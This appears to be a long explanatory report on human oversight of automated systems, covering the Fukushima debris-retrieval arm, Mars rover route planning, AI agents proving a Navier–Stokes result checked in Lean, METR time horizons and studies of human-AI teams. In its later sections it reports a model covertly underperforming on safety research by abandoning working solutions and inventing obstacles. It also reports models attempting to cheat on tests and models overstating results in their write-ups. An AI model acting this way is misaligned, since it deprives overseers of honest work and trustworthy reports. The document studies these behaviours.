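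| Date | Machine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Telescopic rod with a claw, Unit 2 | First debris, about 0.7 grams |
| April 2025 | The same rod with a new camera | Second sample, about 0.2 grams |
| March 2026 | Very small drones, Unit 3 | Pictures of the damaged reactor vessel |
| April 2026 | Fibre-optic camera, Unit 2 | Pictures and radiation readings |
| From October 2026 | 22-metre arm, Unit 2 | Clearing and surveying, with debris to follow |

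The two samples add up to about 0.9 grams, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). That is roughly a billionth of the total. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that TEPCO had wanted up to 3 grams from the first attempt alone and had to suspend work when the rod's camera failed. Workers had also put the pipes that push the rod into place in the wrong order. The Independent reports that these two problems delayed the first retrieval by several months, and that TEPCO trained workers intensively on the pipes before the second.

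TEPCO used drones in Unit 3 because the only usable opening was about 14 centimetres wide, too small for the devices that had worked elsewhere (TEPCO, *Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area) using Micro-drones*, 2026). On the first day, two drones flew for about eight minutes each. TEPCO later built a three-dimensional model from the pictures. The model shows a hole up to three metres across in the bottom of the reactor vessel, according to Xinhua's *日本福岛核事故反应堆压力容器底部存在约3米大洞* (2026). TEPCO hopes to begin large-scale removal of fuel debris from Unit 3 in the 2037 financial year at the earliest.

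### An arm that follows a tested program

The arm now inside Unit 2 has 18 axes of movement and weighs 4.6 tonnes. IRID, the Japanese research institute that developed it, describes its history in *The Project for Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation* (2026). Manufacture began in Britain in 2018, the arm reached Japan in 2021, and IRID delivered it to the plant in April 2026 after years of tests. Iwaki Minpo's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026) reports that TEPCO put it into use on 2 October after four postponements.

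TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) explains how people operate the large robotic arm, which has to pass through an opening with only 10 to 20 millimetres to spare. Engineers tested its movements repeatedly on full-size copies of the pipes and saved the successful ones as programs. An operator in a separate room now runs these programs with a mouse while checking the angle of each joint, the speed, the camera pictures and a virtual model of the surroundings. People manually control a second robot with two arms, which sits in the same sealed box as the large arm and changes its tools and cameras.

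The arm is therefore automated in that the operator doesn't guide each joint, but it doesn't choose its own route as Perseverance does. Its main advantage over the telescopic rod, which workers had to adjust by hand on site, is that people can stay farther away.

Most of the arm's problems so far have been mechanical or electrical. TEPCO's April 2026 report describes a communications failure in testing, which engineers traced to water in a connector and fixed with sealant. In July, with the arm already in the reactor building, the brake on one joint failed to release. The electrical system was sound, and TEPCO concluded that the joint's motor needed replacing.

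Radiation also wears out the machines. Tests could not confirm that the arm's original cameras were as radiation-resistant as their manufacturer had stated, so TEPCO replaced the most exposed ones. The new cameras meet their specifications but cannot survive the dose expected over the whole job, so operators will have to replace them during the work. METI, Japan's industry ministry, reports that an underwater vehicle elsewhere on the site was replaced after nearly reaching its radiation limit.

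### Why learning has played a small part

A learned controller for the arm would have very little to learn from. People have retrieved debris from these reactors only twice, and each reactor melted in its own way. Engineers know too little about the debris to generate realistic practice in a simulator, the way a Go program generates games. *Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, describes the first sample as full of small voids and prone to break up. That sample weighed less than a gram, which is too little to show whether the rest of the debris behaves the same way.

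A mistake could also jam the arm in the reactor and block the opening for months. Signals reach the arm by cable almost instantly, without the delay that led to autonomy on Mars, so people can watch each movement and take as long as they like over the next one.

This may change as the work grows from grams to tonnes. Citing the Nikkei newspaper, Kim (2026) reports in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* that the government and TEPCO plan to set up a consortium by the end of 2026 to discuss robots that AI controls autonomously. Candidates include survey drones and arms that cut and remove pipes. Cutting pipes seems the more promising place to start, because engineers can build as many practice pipes as they want. The new arm is also due to make three-dimensional scans, which would allow more realistic simulations.

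### After the command has gone

On Mars, the oversight gap begins when the rover starts to move. Before then, planners can take hours to review the route, run a simulation and make changes, a review about as careful as any in this field. Once the rover is moving, even at the shortest signal delay, a planner would learn of a mistake four minutes late, and a command would take four more minutes to reach the rover. By then it could have driven another 12 metres.

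During the drive, software takes the place of a human supervisor by stopping the rover if it slips too much or a motor draws too much current. This fits Bainbridge's advice that the response must be automatic when people cannot react in time. However, stopping does not free a wheel that has already sunk, and NASA's Spirit rover never got out of the soft sand it drove into in 2009.

The review is also weakest on sand. AutoNav's map shows the shape of the ground but not how firmly it will hold a wheel. The planners misjudged Summerland Trail from its appearance, and a simulation with 500,000 variables can produce the same error if its model of the soil is wrong.

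Operators at Fukushima can stop the arm at any moment, but they may not be able to get it back. To reduce this risk, they keep the arm straight while it waits inside the vessel, so it is easier to pull out, and they watch the motors' electric current for early signs of failure. Tests showed that they can use the control program and the virtual model to withdraw the arm even if all its cameras fail. If the tip breaks down, they will cut it off and recover the rest, which would end the investigation. If they cannot recover the arm at all, TEPCO would consider cutting it away.

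Longer drives on Mars will make planned routes harder for engineers to review. The engineers improved Claude's route because they had ground-level photographs of the ripples, which Claude had not seen. A rover can only take such photographs of ground near it. If a single plan covered a kilometre, most of the route would be too far away to photograph, and the reviewers would have to judge the sand from much the same orbital pictures that Claude used. They could have the rover stop and send back photographs before any doubtful stretch, but it might lose a day of driving each time.

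## AI agents that work for days on mathematics and software

In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. Endurance helped, because no mathematician could work that long without sleep. It also helped that a program can check every step in mathematics exactly, because one bad step in a long piece of work can ruin everything built on it. Most other work that people now give to AI agents, including much programming, has no exact check. People still have to judge the results, and the agents produce more than people have time to read.

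### How an agent outlasts its working memory

An *AI agent* is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools. Suppose a company asks one to move its billing program to a new database. The loop works like this:

1. The model takes in the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. It outputs an action, such as opening a file or running a test.
3. The surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
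4. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or cost.

A model's *context window* is the text it can take in at once, and it serves as the model's working memory. The model's weights stay fixed during the job, so the agent loses anything that drops out of the window unless it has stored a copy elsewhere. Moving a database can involve thousands of files and test results, which may not fit in the window.

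Engineers have several ways to work around a model's limited context window. The agent can keep notes in a file and reread them. When the window is nearly full, the model can write a summary and continue from the summary alone. A fresh copy of the model can also use the notes to take over one part of the job. For hard problems, several copies can make separate attempts, and a test or a person then picks the best result.

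Notes and summaries leave things out and can contain mistakes. If the agent wrongly blames a failed test on a slow network and writes "ignore test 14" in its notes, every later copy starts from that error. A fresh copy may notice the mistake because it doesn't start from the reasoning that led to it, but it has the same weights as the previous copy and therefore the same blind spots.

### Eighty-eight hours on Navier–Stokes

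The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a *singularity*, in which the speed grows without limit within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

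OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that a fluid's speed can grow without limit when a smooth outside force acts on it. The fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward, growing longer and thinner. The vortex's centre speeds up as it shrinks, while the total energy stays finite. The force stays smooth throughout, so the unlimited speed comes from the fluid's own motion.

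On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two stating that flows stay smooth and two stating that they can break down. The researchers gave the two kinds to separate groups.

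The turning point was a result on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents worked on them for about 50 hours and proved that a singularity can form. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to other groups. They also switched the agents to a better version of the model partway through. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

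Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The mathematicians supervised the work without having to approve each step. They made few decisions compared with the millions of messages the agents exchanged, but they chose which problem to concentrate on and which earlier result to build on.

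According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge were using on a related one; OpenAI denies having seen their work but cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof of a singularity without any outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao described the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

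### What an agent-hour is worth

If all 10,000 agents had run from start to finish, the total would be

$$10{,}000\ \text{agents} \times 88\ \text{hours} = 880{,}000\ \text{agent-hours}$$

A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that many hours. The true total was probably lower, because OpenAI moved many of the agents to Navier–Stokes only after the Euler result.

Agent-hours measure how much machinery OpenAI ran, and there is no fixed rate for converting them into human hours, so the total does not mean that the agents did 440 years of a mathematician's work. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or roughly 148,000 per agent-hour. That is around 110,000 words an hour, about the length of a novel and far more than any mathematician writes or needs to write. Agent-hours can also include time spent repeating another agent's work, following the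 same dead end or waiting for a program to finish. The same model would get more done in an hour on faster chips.

The average agent produced 13 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window 13 times. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or about 270 each. They shared their findings as text, not as the pooled weight changes that Hinton describes.

Money is a more useful measure of the effort. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million.

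### One error in a hundred

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99 per cent of the time, and a single error spoils the result. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all 100 steps right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If an agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each step right, its chance of getting 1,000 steps right is about 1 in 23,000. It can finish all 1,000 steps without tiring, but the result will almost certainly be wrong.

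If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, and any error ruins the job, the longest job it has an even chance of completing is about 69 steps. Halving the error rate doubles this to about 138. An improvement in reliability that hardly shows on short jobs can therefore let an agent complete much longer ones.

A checker can do much more. Say an agent makes an error on a share e of its attempts at a step, and the checker catches a share c of those errors. Whenever it catches one, the agent tries the step again. An attempt can be right, wrong and caught, or wrong and missed. Caught attempts don't count, because the agent repeats them, so the chance that a step ends up wrong is the share of missed errors among the attempts that remain:

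$$\frac{e(1-c)}{1-ec}$$

If e is 0.01 and a checker catches 90 per cent of errors, this is about 0.001, a tenth of the original error rate. The table gives the chance that every step in a job is right.

| Steps | No checker | Catches 90% of errors | Catches 99% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.004% | 36% |

Each tenfold reduction in the errors the checker misses lets the agent do about ten times as many steps at the same overall reliability. This adds little work, since the agent has to repeat only about one step in a hundred.

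Checking only the final result helps less. Ten separate attempts at the 100-step job have a 99 per cent chance of including a correct one, and a final check can pick it out. Without that check, the company would not know which of the ten answers to use. The 1,000-step job would need about 16,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, so checking along the way takes much less work.

Real errors are less random than this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help with the tasks where it sometimes succeeds. Where it always fails, a checker can reject the wrong answers, but more attempts don't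 produce a right one.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. The writer first states the theorem in Lean's formal language. Each step of the proof must follow, by fixed rules, from definitions, axioms or earlier results. A small core program, the *kernel*, checks all of this. If a proof cancels x from both sides of an equation without showing that x is not zero, Lean rejects it.

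Lean comes very close to catching every error in a proof. It also shows where a proof fails, so an agent can repair that step and try again. The rules of Go provide a similar check in self-play by determining who won. After the agents had found the Navier–Stokes proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. Mathematicians didn't have to read the 130 billion tokens to know that the proof was correct.

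People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they care about. If the formal statement had left out the requirement that the force be smooth, Lean would have accepted a valid proof of a much less interesting result. An expert can manage this check because the statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof.

Lean also can't make anyone understand why a theorem is true. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter criticising AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of verification, credit and the passing on of understanding. The complaint about verification doesn't fit this case well, since OpenAI released a Lean version with the proof. The complaint about understanding is stronger, because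 mathematicians use the ideas in one proof to find others, and they can do that only once they understand it.

### How long a task agents can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Its *time horizon* for a model is the task length at which an agent built on the model succeeds half the time. METR obtains it as follows:

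1. It pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, it has to estimate the time.
2. It runs the agent six times on each task. A program scores the results.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

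One way to write the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half. Take an agent with a horizon of 40 hours, and let b be 1 for simplicity. It succeeds on 80 per cent of 10-hour tasks, but reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about 24 minutes. An agent that can complete half of all week-long tasks may still be too unreliable to leave alone with a half-hour one if a mistake would be expensive.

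GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) had one of 50 minutes, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains METR's latest measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that rate continued for another year, the horizon would grow tenfold, to about ten working weeks.

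METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, so a one-week horizon doesn't mean that an agent runs for a week. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people or agents could share them out. Its typical long task is more like fixing a complex program in which each repair reveals a new fault, and the next repair depends on what the agent has already tried.

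The exact horizons are uncertain, especially for the best models, because METR has few tasks long enough to test them. In the test version METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 of 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of its figures for how long people take are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a test task.

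The trend is more robust than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves rose by 28 to 47 per cent when the analysis included people's failed attempts. However, equal growth in the horizon does not always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

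The automatic scoring also has weaknesses. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat, which it detected at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. For such a checker, c in the formula above is not constant, because a model trained to pass tests may learn to make errors the tests miss.

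### Work without an exact checker

METR's tasks are better defined than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. The November update therefore included a few tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. There are too few of these tasks to show how fast models are improving.

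In AI research, an experiment can measure how well a new method works, but each one costs money, and no program can tell in advance which ideas are worth testing. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

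Epoch AI has also tried newer models on its own everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the organization expects of its employees.

Tests often provide a partial check on software. A test can show that a billing program calculates the right total, but usually not whether the next engineer can understand the code. An agent might copy the same tax calculation into nine files and every test would still pass, but someone would have to find and update all nine copies when the tax rate changed.

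The coding company Cognition tries to measure this wider notion of quality in *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026). It grades an agent's change on whether the project's *maintainer*, the person responsible for the code, would merge it (accept it into the project). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 49.1 per cent for Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. This is a strong result on a demanding test, but maintainers still can't accept the agent's changes without checking them.

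The gap between tidy tasks and real ones may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's measurements with internal data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 per cent success, the forecasts were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, the internal horizons were about 16 and 9 minutes, so the forecasts were around nine hours and six. The exact ratios deserve little weight, since they compare extrapolated figures with each company's own way of timing tasks. The direction of the gap is more believable, because OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

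### What the remaining human share costs

AI writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, so agents completed only about one change in eight without such help. That help could be anything from a one-line correction to writing half the change, so the 88 per cent figure doesn't measure how much human work remains.

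Even a small amount of human work per change limits how much faster agents can make a team. Suppose an engineer used to spend four hours on each change. An agent now does most of the work, but 88 per cent of changes still need an hour of the engineer's time and the rest need none. The average change then takes

$$0.88 \times 1\ \text{hour} + 0.12 \times 0\ \text{hours} = 0.88\ \text{hours}$$

of human time, so the engineer can handle about 4.5 times as many changes as before. Making the agent ten times faster would not raise this figure at all. The engineer would simply have a longer queue to get through, as Waymo's remote agents did during the San Francisco blackout. The team gains more if fewer changes need a person, or if each one needs less time.

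A team under pressure can also shorten the queue by reading each change less carefully. The team approves more changes right away, but the errors it misses may not appear for months. This creates an oversight gap even though a person still approves every change.

### More than people can read

One person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 740 years to finish everything the agents wrote on Navier–Stokes. Lean checked the proof, so nobody had to read all that text to verify it. Reviewers have no equivalent of Lean when agents write a market analysis or redesign a company's software, so they have to decide what to leave unread.

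People checking the work could read only the agent's own summary, but the write-ups in Epoch AI's test overstated the results, so the summary may be what most needs checking. They could read a random sample, which would reveal common faults but probably miss a rare and serious one. Or they could watch the agents as they work, but their vigilance would decline, as it did in Mackworth's clock test.

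Academic reviewers already face this problem. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its previous two editions. *STOC 2027 Submissions* (November 2026), a public list, shows 1,665. At three reviews per paper, the conference would need about 2,600 more reviews than before, and the number of qualified experts has not doubled.

The conference's programme committee explains its experimental rules in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). It says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may therefore submit no more than five papers each. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so a careless paper can damage its authors' reputations even if it is rejected. Each paper also needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use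 AI.

The video is the most interesting of these rules because it takes less effort for someone who understands the proof than for someone who doesn't. But an author could read out an AI-written explanation, and reviewers can't ask questions during a recording. Live questions would be a better test, but they would take more of the experts' time, which the conference lacks. Allowing reviewers to use AI saves some of that time, but a reviewer's model may overlook the same mistakes as the author's, particularly if both use the same model.

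Reading all of an agent's output would still not solve the problem if the agent does worse work than it could. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did this on some AI safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks with two different descriptions. It completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when told the work was research into making AI more capable, and about 10 per cent when told it was safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

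The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. A refusal would at least have let a person decide what to do next. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. It is hard to spot in a single piece of work, because a researcher who reads that an approach failed would have to know it could have succeeded. Agents also often fail for ordinary reasons, and they completed only 16 per cent of the items even under the more favourable description. The difference became clear only when OpenAI compared many tasks that were alike except for their stated purpose.

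GPT-6 Astra also wrote the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof. If it had done this badly, Lean would have rejected the proof and OpenAI would have known at once. Safety research rarely has such a check, so a laboratory that gives such research to agents would need to keep running comparisons like OpenAI's or have people repeat some of the work.

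## Experiments on whether human-machine teams beat their better member

A person and a machine working together on a task often do worse than the better of the two would alone. In 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, human-machine teams on average did better than people alone but worse than their better member, and experiments with newer AI show the same pattern. One common reason is that people overrule the machine at the wrong times. Two studies suggest that it is often better to let the machine decide some cases and people decide the rest.

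### Pooling 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from experiments that measured people alone, the machine alone and the two together. Many trials, including MASAI, don't measure the machine alone, so they can't test whether the team beats its better member.

The experiments scored performance in different units, such as percentage correct or ratings of quality. To put them on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

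$$g = J \times \frac{\text{team's average} - \text{baseline's average}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small experiments to exaggerate gaps. A positive g means the team did better than the baseline. The 106 experiments supplied 370 values of g because some tested several versions of a team.

On average, teams did better than people alone (augmentation) but worse than their better member (no synergy). The average g was 0.64 compared with people alone and −0.23 compared with the better member (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average team would score 6.4 points more than people alone and 2.3 points less than the better member.

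The average is a poor guide to any particular team, because nearly all of the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments. The figure of 0.64 may also be too high, since there were signs that researchers more readily publish results in which teams outperform people alone. There were no such signs for the negative figure, but its baseline is demanding. It compares the team with whichever member did better in the experiment, and an organisation often has to choose between them before it knows which is better.

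### Which teams did well

Vaccaro and colleagues found two differences between teams that gained and teams that lost.

| Type of experiment | Average g against the better member |
|---|---|
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 |
| Person better than the machine | +0.46 |
| Machine better than the person | −0.54 |

The result for creating rests on only 34 values, and its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between creating and deciding was significant. The researchers suggest that creative work has parts suited to each member. A person might think of the idea for a picture and leave the routine detail to the machine. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

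It mattered even more which member was stronger. One of the pooled studies used the same set-up for several tasks, with a machine that was equally accurate on each. On two of them the teams did very differently:

| Task | People alone | Machine alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone says that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the machine. People who spot fake reviews at little better than chance have no good way to tell which of the machine's answers are wrong.

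Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. If people favour their own first answers, the team's score stays close to the person's, which helps when the person is the stronger member and hurts when the machine is. This can't explain the bird result, however, because a team that scores 90 per cent when its members score 81 and 73 per cent must be choosing well between their answers.

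Official hurricane track forecasts, which fell short of DeepMind's model, fit the pattern too.

### The same test with generative AI

These experiments ended in mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI, so the result could be out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October 2026 for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The new analysis has 1,955 values of g from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the first.

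Human-machine teams did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.53, but worse than their better member, with an average g of −0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the gap to −0.20. The two analyses' intervals overlap, so the change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that teams are getting worse. The negative result still counts against the hope that generative AI would produce synergy by itself.

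Only 171 of the 1,955 values come from experiments that tested the machine alone, and these experiments may involve different tasks from the rest. The use of AI agents may also have introduced errors. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent, from another company's model family, found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in its own sample of 30.

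A human-machine team can do much worse than the machine alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave physicians difficult diagnostic cases. The median score was 76 per cent for physicians who could use GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those who couldn't, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

Experiments are slow, so even recent papers often report on old models. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (November 2026) used GPT-4o and the small model Llama-3.1-8B. People improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with either model, and they gained even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave one-way advice, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. This suggests that conversation helps people in a way that one-way advice does not.

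The paper calls these gains synergy, but it measures them against people alone, so they count as augmentation in the sense used here. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) compares teams using the same two models with each model alone. It found that GPT-4o did better without a person, while Llama was close to the point where adding a person is worthwhile.

### How much a team could gain

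Suppose a person is right 80 per cent of the time and a machine 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in 2 per cent of cases (0.20 × 0.10). If the team chose the right answer whenever at least one of them had it, the team would be right 98 per cent of the time.

The errors of a person and a machine are rarely independent, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Let b be the share of cases that both get wrong. The team's accuracy can then be at most 1 − b. If the machine is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, the share of all cases in which the person is right and the machine is wrong is only 0.10 − b. If b rises to 6 per cent, the team's maximum accuracy falls to 94 per cent. At 10 per cent, the person is wrong every time the machine is, so asking the person cannot improve on the machine's accuracy.

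The team also has to pick the right answer when its members disagree. Say the person has the final word and insists on their own answer in a share c of the cases where only they are right, and in a share u of the cases where only the machine is right. The team's accuracy is

$$0.90 + c\,(0.10 - b) - u\,(0.20 - b)$$

The table takes c as 75 per cent, so the person catches three-quarters of the machine errors they could catch.

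| Both wrong (b) | Ceiling | Team if u is 25% | Team if u is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 91.5% | 87% |
| 6% | 94% | 89.5% | 86% |
| 10% | 90% | 87.5% | 85% |

Only one of these six teams beats the machine. With independent errors, the machine is right and the person wrong in 18 per cent of cases, and the reverse holds in 8 per cent. The person therefore has more than twice as many chances to replace a correct machine answer as to correct a wrong one. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove the general rule in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* If the machine is more accurate and the team keeps every answer on which both agree, the team beats the machine exactly when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong.

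### Doctors who kept their own answer

Campagner and colleagues also counted who was right in seven medical studies. In each one, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the machine's and then gave a final answer. The figures below are calculated from their counts for three of the studies. The ceiling is the share of cases in which the doctor's first answer or the machine's was right.

| Study | Doctors alone | Machine alone | Team | Ceiling |
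|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 94.6% |
| Heart traces (ECGs) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 79.9% |
| Videos of bowel lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 87.0% |

In the bowel study, the doctors and the machine were both wrong in 13 per cent of cases, about twice the 6.3 per cent expected if their errors were independent. These shared errors lowered the team's highest possible accuracy from 93.7 per cent to 87 per cent. The team still beat both of its members, which happened in three of the seven studies.

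In the knee study, the team could have performed very well but hardly improved on the doctors. The doctors changed their answer in only 46 of the 284 cases where they were wrong and the machine was right, and they kept it in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right and the machine was wrong.

Campagner and colleagues' counts show that, in all four studies without synergy, doctors rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice (238 times against 21 for the knee scans). This suggests that the teams failed because doctors too often refused the machine's corrections. Campagner and colleagues instead blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine makes people less willing to correct it, but these doctors corrected it readily enough.

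This looks like the opposite of the automation bias that Dratsch and colleagues found in radiologists reading mammograms. The order of events may explain some of the difference, since those radiologists saw the suggestion along with the scan, whereas the doctors here had already committed to an answer. Asking for people's opinions first may protect against automation bias but also make them more stubborn.

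### Radiologists with a machine better than most of them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on what goes wrong when experts combine a machine's prediction with their own. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the machine's predictions, the patient's clinical history or both. The machine, CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 X-rays but had no access to the histories. Since many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers took the average opinion of five specialists as the correct answer.

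The machine was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, even though their estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to the machine's. Their accuracy rose when the machine made confident predictions that a condition was absent and fell when its predictions were uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, which shows that the radiologists had useful information that the machine lacked.

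Agarwal and colleagues describe how the radiologists changed their minds with a formula for the odds that a patient has a condition:

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{own odds})^{0.88} \times L^{0.26}$$

L is the strength of the machine's evidence, meaning how many times more likely its prediction is for a patient with the condition than for one without it. If the two pieces of evidence were independent, a perfect reasoner would set both exponents to 1. The radiologists' exponent of 0.26 means they gave the machine's evidence far too little weight.

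The machine's advice did harm because the radiologists treated its prediction as new evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just read. They also gave the advice too little weight, but that mistake alone would only have made good advice less helpful.

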